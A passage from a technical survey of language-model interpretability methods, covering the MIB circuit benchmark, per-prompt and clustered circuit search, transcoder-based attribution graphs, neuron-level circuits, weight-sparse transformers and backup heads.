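Mueller and colleagues built MIB partly because researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for both goals. Its circuit track covers the Mary and John task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model performs that task reasonably well.

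Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 50%. MIB plots faithfulness against the share of edges kept, $k$, and computes two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do on the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. A method normally supplies different circuits for each metric, ranking edges by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute values of their scores for CMD. The same method can therefore have a CMD near 0, meaning a faithfulness close to 1 for most circuit sizes, and a CPR above 2.

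Averaging over sizes removes the need to pick one, but it gives little weight to small circuits. Sizes below 1% of the edges make up 1% of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.07. Random circuits, which recover almost nothing until they include nearly the whole model, score about 0.7. A low CMD therefore provides little information about circuits as small as ACDC's 68 edges, about 0.2% of the graph.

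The version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients that blends the inputs did best on average among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested first. Methods that select whole components did poorly, partly because MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing edges. Scores computed with counterfactual values beat those computed with averages, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because MIB also tests the circuits with counterfactual values.

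They also trained a model to implement a known circuit for the Mary and John task, so that they could check the edges directly. They scored each method on how reliably it ranked true edges above false ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The version that blends activations layer by layer scored highest, at 0.81, and the version that did best overall scored 0.71. Exact patching of single edges, which they ran on fewer examples, scored only 0.28. Results from one artificial model aren't enough to establish which method is best, but whether a circuit behaves like the full model is evidently a separate question from whether it contains the right edges.

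### The shared task and later results

Three teams entered eight methods in total in the circuit track of a public competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores on a private test set, whose Mary and John sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

Nikankin and colleagues entered their integer program with a filter for edges whose scores change sign and a required minimum share of edges with positive scores. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, built a hybrid method that averages the scores from three kinds of edge attribution patching with those from an Edge Pruning run that started from attribution scores.

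| Method | CMD: names, GPT-2 | CMD: names, Qwen | CMD: colours, Qwen | CPR: names, GPT-2 | CPR: names, Qwen | CPR: colours, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
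| Mondorf and colleagues (hybrid) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD and that the hybrid had the strongest CPR. The CPR gains are clear for GPT-2. Most of the CMD differences on the names task are about 0.01 or 0.02, and the selection method that helped on that task had a CMD of 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients on the inputs. In their own public tests, Nikankin and colleagues improved CMD over the greedy search in four of six cases, by less than 5% each time, and made it slightly worse in the other two.

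The third team, Brunello and colleagues (2025), scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their CMD on the names task was 0.02 in GPT-2, among the best results, but 0.57 in Qwen, not far below the 0.72 of random circuits.

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) claims the best results on the circuit track for a method called GIM. GIM changes the backward pass so that parts that can stand in for each other still get credit. The paper compares GIM with the hybrid and other methods, but it uses the public test set, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

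### A circuit for one prompt

Researchers found each of these circuits for a task, which in practice means a set of prompts they consider similar. But someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer has only one prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) searches for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on that prompt alone.

In program slicing, fixing the input can only make the smallest valid slice smaller, but in GPT-2 small, searching for a circuit on a single sentence gave worse results than searching on the whole dataset. For the Mary and John task, a circuit with 1,000 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset, while circuits of the same size for single sentences recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and interactions between edges. Averaging over many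 prompts dilutes an edge's occasional high scores, which isn't possible with a single prompt.

The usual faithfulness score also becomes erratic. Its denominator is the difference between the model's performance on the normal and counterfactual prompts, which can be tiny, or even negative, for a single prompt. Wu and Barez therefore use normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF). In terms of the ordinary score $f$, it is

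$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\big(|1 - f|,\ 1\big)$$

Three examples use marketing questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The model is Llama-3.2-1B, and its performance is the probability it assigns to the right option minus the average probability it assigns to the other three.

| Edges kept | Model, normal prompt | Model, counterfactual | Circuit | $f$ | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
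| 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

NDF always lies between 0 and 1, and it penalizes overshooting the model and falling short of it equally. But it still divides by the difference between the two prompts. That difference is only 0.12 here, so the first circuit scores 0 even though it differs from the model by only 0.14.

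To find better circuits, Wu and Barez score the edges on the original question and on nine paraphrases of it. They build a circuit from each set of scores, run all ten on the original question and keep the most faithful. On MMLU, circuits chosen this way had an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges. Integrated gradients on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to do as well. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases didn't help.

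So small circuits can reproduce much of the behaviour on one question, and the ordinary search was failing to find them. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the best of ten tries is chosen using the same measure and the same question as the final score. Wu and Barez found that all the 500-edge circuits for one Mary and John sentence shared 66 edges. That is far more than random selection would produce, though circuits built from similar sentences would probably overlap anyway.

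In a more independent test, they took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical gender and removed gender-related signals from the components in each sentence's best and worst circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. Circuits with a higher NDF therefore seem to matter more to the model's behaviour, at least on these sentences.

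### One dataset, several mechanisms

A larger set of prompts makes scores steadier, but the model may not handle all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition prompts with entity-binding prompts, which list the object in each box and stop just before naming what one of the boxes contains. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B using integrated gradients and kept 5% of the edges.

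| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixed prompts works for both addition and entity binding, although neither single-task circuit works for the other task. Of the mixed-prompt circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The circuit is a valid slice for the combined set of prompts, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as one mechanism, because high faithfulness does not show that it is one.

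Examples of a single task can also differ in ways that are easy to overlook but affect whether a circuit works. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in a sentence or which box a question is about. They tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another, using 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

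The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure could also mean that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something more. Even in the seven pairs, the circuits shared many edges. The median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts when they counted failures, but apparently not for variation in the prompts they used to find the circuits.

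As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching. For each prompt, they find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution score. They then cluster prompts with similar sets and search for a circuit in each cluster. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs, although they had specified the number of clusters in advance.

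The evidence from the circuits themselves was weaker. Circuits from different clusters clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, while random splits of the prompts produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems right because the clusters depend on the same attribution scores as the circuits.

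## Replacement models and attribution graphs

The circuits described so far consist of a model's own attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons. Any of these components may have several unrelated functions, so a circuit that includes a neuron for one function also includes its other functions.

A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each concept activates a different pair. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts, as long as they rarely occur together. But each neuron responds to three unrelated concepts, so ablating it damages the representations of all three.

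If networks work this way, the concepts would make better nodes than the neurons. To find these concepts, researchers train a second network to express the first one's activations as a combination of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space that ideally responds to one recognisable property of the input.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which describes a software library for tracing features, write the second network as

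$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $h$ is a vector of activations, $z$ lists how active each feature is, and $f$ replaces negative values (in some versions, also small positive ones) with zero. In a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, the output $\hat{h}$ is a reconstruction of $h$. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible while keeping most of $z$ at zero. There are often 32 or more times as many features as numbers in $h$.

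Six features are enough for the four-neuron layer. The feature for neurons 1 and 2 adds their activations and subtracts 1, so it equals 1 for its own concept and 0 for any other single concept. When it equals 1, it adds 1 to the reconstructed value of both neurons. The reconstruction fails if the concept for neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the one for neurons 3 and 4. All four neurons are then active, so all six features turn on and the reconstruction gives each neuron a value of 3 instead of 1.

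A sparse feature circuit is a graph whose nodes are sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Each node's score estimates how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero, and each edge's weight estimates the direct effect of one feature on another. Researchers usually compute both from gradients, because each SAE describes the activations at one place in the network and doesn't replace the MLP blocks between that place and the next.

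A transcoder replaces an MLP block. It has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation, not just the state before or after it.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs from a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. They work at Anthropic, and they applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block at that layer and every later one:

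$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises

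$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the true outputs $y^{\ell}$. The second penalises active features, with $\lambda$ and $c$ controlling how strongly. Because tanh levels off at 1, a feature with a bracketed value of 3 adds $0.995\lambda$, and one with a value of 6 adds hardly more. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features. It includes the length of each feature's output vectors so that training can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

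The cross-layer design shortens the graphs by combining steps, since models often amplify the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version put all of these features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the original model may have taken all seven steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph would then misrepresent how the model works.

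A replacement model is the original model with all its MLP blocks swapped for transcoder features. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so this isn't a rate for ordinary text. Reconstruction was worse for Haiku, with a normalised error of 21.7% for 30 million features, compared with 11.5% for the smaller 18-layer model, even though Haiku's replacement had more active features per token (235 on average, compared with 88).

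Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports similar results from an outside attempt. The company trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and got a token accuracy of 59%, with an average of 79 features active per token.

### Error nodes and frozen attention

A replacement model that agrees with the original half of the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. In the graph, this difference appears as an error node, which affects later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation. They also freeze the attention weights and the residual stream's rescaling factors at their values from the original run.

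The adjusted model, called the local replacement model, produces exactly the same outputs as the original model on that prompt. It would do so no matter how bad the transcoder was, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

Freezing makes the effect of one feature on another linear. A feature adds a vector to the residual stream, attention heads copy it to other tokens with fixed weights, and a later feature takes a weighted sum of what arrives. With the attention weights and rescaling factors held constant, doubling the first feature's activation doubles its contribution to that sum. The weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

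$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W^{\ell_s \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec},s}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $J_{\ell \to t}$ combines all the routes from layer $\ell$ to $t$ that pass only through frozen attention heads or straight along the residual stream. Routes through other features appear in the graph as separate edges. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, and one backward pass from the feature gives all of them. Unlike the gradient estimates used for patching, these edge weights aren't approximations, though they are exact only for the local replacement model.

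### Pruning by influence

Around a hundred features may be active at each token, and even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues compute how much each node influences the output over all paths. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value and divide by the total for the node it enters, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence over paths of every length is

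$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Take a graph with one input token, two features called F and G, one error node and one output.

| Edge | Weight | Share of the receiving node's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token → F | 4 | 1 |
| F → G | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error → G | −1 | 0.25 |
| F → output | 2 | 0.25 |
| G → output | 6 | 0.75 |

G's influence on the output is 0.75. F's influence is 0.25 directly plus 0.75 × 0.75 through G, or about 0.81. The token's influence is the same because F has no other input. The error node's influence is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Tracing back from the output therefore leads to the token 81% of the time and to the error node 19% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues call the 81% figure the replacement score.

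A node's influence can differ from the effect of ablating it. Removing the error node would raise G's value from 2 to 3 and the output from 8 to 11, an increase of 38%. The shares don't reflect this increase because they leave out signs. In tests on 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72.

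Error nodes can account for much of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues present one graph as representative, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Its replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence began at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, that share was 63%. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of inputs to influential nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. It was 0.80 for the first graph. In a much worse case, Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

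Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for a chosen share of the total influence, normally 80%. It then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The table shows how the threshold affects a graph for one acronym prompt, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
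|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues say they picked the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, so the exclusion rule depends partly on how much a person can take in.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku's answers on a range of tasks. In the introductory example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin.

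They labelled the features in the pruned graph by looking at texts that activate them, then grouped features with similar roles by hand. The main route from prompt to answer has three steps:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin", which raise its logit.

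There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas, so both explanations are partly right.

To check this, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain unless the answer depends on an intermediate step that represents the state.

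The arithmetic graphs predict the effects of interventions less consistently. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, some of which estimate the size of the sum while another computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. This fits the graph, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92.

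Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and mainly publish the successes. The other models that researchers have graphed are mostly smaller and have openly available weights. Hanna and colleagues describe a library that handles models of up to 14 billion weights and supports common families such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Training the transcoders takes most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for 2 million features on a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-weight version.

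### How much the interventions confirm

Some of these confirmations are automatic. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. If they also keep attention fixed, a feature that reads from the residual stream at that layer has to respond as the edge weight predicts. The informative result is whether, further downstream, suppressing the Dallas feature weakens the Texas feature and this in turn changes the answer. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's actual output as the best evidence.

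The changes are also large. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect on the output, so experimenters usually push it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Ameisen and colleagues typically report the range of layers where the effect is strongest. Experimenters also usually change whole groups of features at once. Such experiments can confirm that a group matters in roughly the way the graph suggests, but they test few of the specific edge weights.

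A more systematic comparison was less encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, and the responses differed more in size than in direction.

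Goodfire chose a task that had already been studied so that it could compare its graph with earlier findings. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 small that, given a starting year, promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" contained features that promote large numbers. But the strongest of them promoted nearly the same years whatever the starting year was, so it would support 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years between 06 and 14. The transcoder had apparently divided the comparison into pieces that the neurons don't have. The strongest feature does seem to involve a comparison, because in the texts that activate it most, which are full of dates, it responds to the larger years. Goodfire suggests that its effect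 on the output may not look like a comparison because the analysis measures each feature in isolation.

### Why the model attended there

Freezing attention makes the edges exact, but the graph then omits whatever determined the attention weights. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" token, but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

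Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover it. Before softmax, a head's attention score for an earlier token multiplies information from the current token by information from the earlier one. If features make up both, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

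Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the current token, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the earlier token, and $W_{QK}$ is one of the head's matrices. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features drew the head's attention.

This is only useful if the researcher knows which heads carried an edge. Information may pass between features several layers apart through any sequence of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, five layers allow 13⁵, or 371,293, possible sequences, counting the option of bypassing each layer. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and each path along it passes through at most one head. They can then calculate each head's contribution to the edge. But this loses the transcoders' linear treatment of MLP blocks, and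 the attributions through those blocks may hold only very close to the prompt.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at the two positions, and also tended to attend to names in general. Kamath and colleagues prevented 3 to 10% of the heads from matching the aunt-or-uncle feature at the "Sally" token. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts.

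They also returned to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph attributed the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options. The new one shows heads attending to the tokens of that option because features for a correct answer are active there.

A high score doesn't fully explain why a head attends to a token, because softmax makes the tokens compete. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for such effects by hand. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still describe a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a token, and propose splitting the space in which a head compares tokens into a few interpretable parts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present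 an interactive tool for studying individual heads.

### Features that stayed off

An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by a constant, so an inactive feature's edges all have weight zero and the feature never appears in the graph. But a model may give an answer because a feature is inactive. For example, Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the graph includes the Jordan features but omits the features they suppressed.

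Relevant slicing fills this gap for programs. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph and trace what suppressed it, but they have to know which of tens of millions of features to add. In this case, Lindsey and colleagues paired prompts about known names with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

The fixed weights between features don't depend on the prompt, so analyzing them would give something closer to a static slice. But they are hard to interpret because millions of features share one residual stream, which connects almost all of them. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights were between features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Discarding such pairs makes the remaining connections much easier to interpret, but it also removes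 any pair in which one feature always keeps the other off.

### Circuits made of neurons

This work assumes that neurons make poor nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons often used the numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. The paper uses the neurons' own activations, before that mixing.

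One study tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do". For each of four sentence types, it scored the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. Using activations instead of block outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness. SAE features still did somewhat better than activations when nodes were scored with integrated gradients, but scoring with RelP closed the gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons nearly reproduced the full model's preference for the right verb, and ablating only those neurons did about as much damage as ablating every neuron.

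They also repeated the Dallas example with a chat-tuned version of the same model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or reversing each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Across 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

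A graph of neurons needs no extra training and has no error nodes, because the neurons are the model's own. But people can't necessarily understand a circuit just because it is small. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and one of the two in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. There are also far more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges instead of nodes, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

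Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues did compare their transcoders with neurons and found the transcoders much better, including on automated ratings of interpretability, but they ignored every neuron whose activation was below a cutoff. Arora and colleagues object that nobody has run the same tracing method with ordinary neurons in place of the transcoder features, which would be the fairest test.

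### Models trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many places.

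In these models, the exclusion rule from program slicing does some work again. A weight of zero means that there is no connection, whatever the input, so no one has to decide whether its effect is small enough to ignore. (Thresholds are still necessary for the connections that remain.)

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each other node's activation with its average over general training text. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from a dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so those nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

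The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark comes next. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Because these graphs include the signals that direct attention, they show how the head finds the opening mark, which freezing attention would have hidden.

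A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. A high average indicates that one list is inside another. Because a long list dilutes the average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the complete model would fail on long nested lists. It did, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than a high faithfulness score on the sentences used to find it.

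The circuits are harder to read for more complicated tasks. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of the dense models it tested.

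The main obstacle is that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a leading model. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In a four-layer example, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

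## Redundant parts and parts that act together

Most patching and attribution scores measure the effect of changing one part while the rest of the network stays the same. A low score justifies excluding a part only if the parts contribute separately. The following examples show three ways a network could combine two parts, $a$ and $b$, that both equal 1 on the normal input and 0 on the counterfactual.

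| Output | Normal run | Remove one part | Remove both | Counterfactual run | Restore one part | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a + b$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Here, removing a part means noising it (putting its counterfactual value into the normal run), and restoring it means denoising it. In the example where the output is the maximum of two parts, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who excluded every part with no effect would exclude both and get an output of 0. Critical slicing fails in the same way when it deletes two lines of a program that can each replace the other.

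Denoising finds both parts when the output is their maximum, since restoring either one restores the output. But it misses both when the output is their minimum, because restoring one has no effect until the other is restored too. Noising easily finds both parts of the minimum. The two methods agree only when the output is the sum of the parts.

Even when noising finds the parts, their scores can be misleading. Each part of the minimum has an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2, although the output can fall by only 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect measured by patching one component includes an interaction term, which depends on the state of the other components. In the table, this term is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, which is −1 for the maximum, 1 for the minimum and 0 for the sum. They report that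 in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task, parts whose importance depends on other parts look either irrelevant or more important than they are.

### Backup heads

Researchers first noticed the problem in a language model while studying the same circuit. Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name to the output. To check whether other heads did the same thing, they knocked out all three at once, and the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5%.

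They then repeated their path patching in the damaged model and found other heads that now contributed directly to the answer. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". These heads are also active in the intact model, where four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

A backup of this kind is harder to find than either part of the maximum, because it may do little until the primary part fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a minimal version. The input is $u$, the primary part normally computes $x = u$, and the output is

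$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad f(x, u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $u = 1$, the primary part supplies the whole output and the backup $f$ is 0. Removing the primary part activates the backup, so $y$ stays at 1. Removing only the backup also leaves $y$ at 1. Denoising finds the primary part but not the backup, because restoring the backup's 0 has no effect. As a result, neither removal nor denoising distinguishes the backup from a part unrelated to the task.

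### The Hydra effect and later measurements

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which would reward the network for working when parts fail. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

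One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first is how much the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The second is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated, meaning its output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the second measure was smaller, although it should be at least as large because ablation also removes information that later layers might use.

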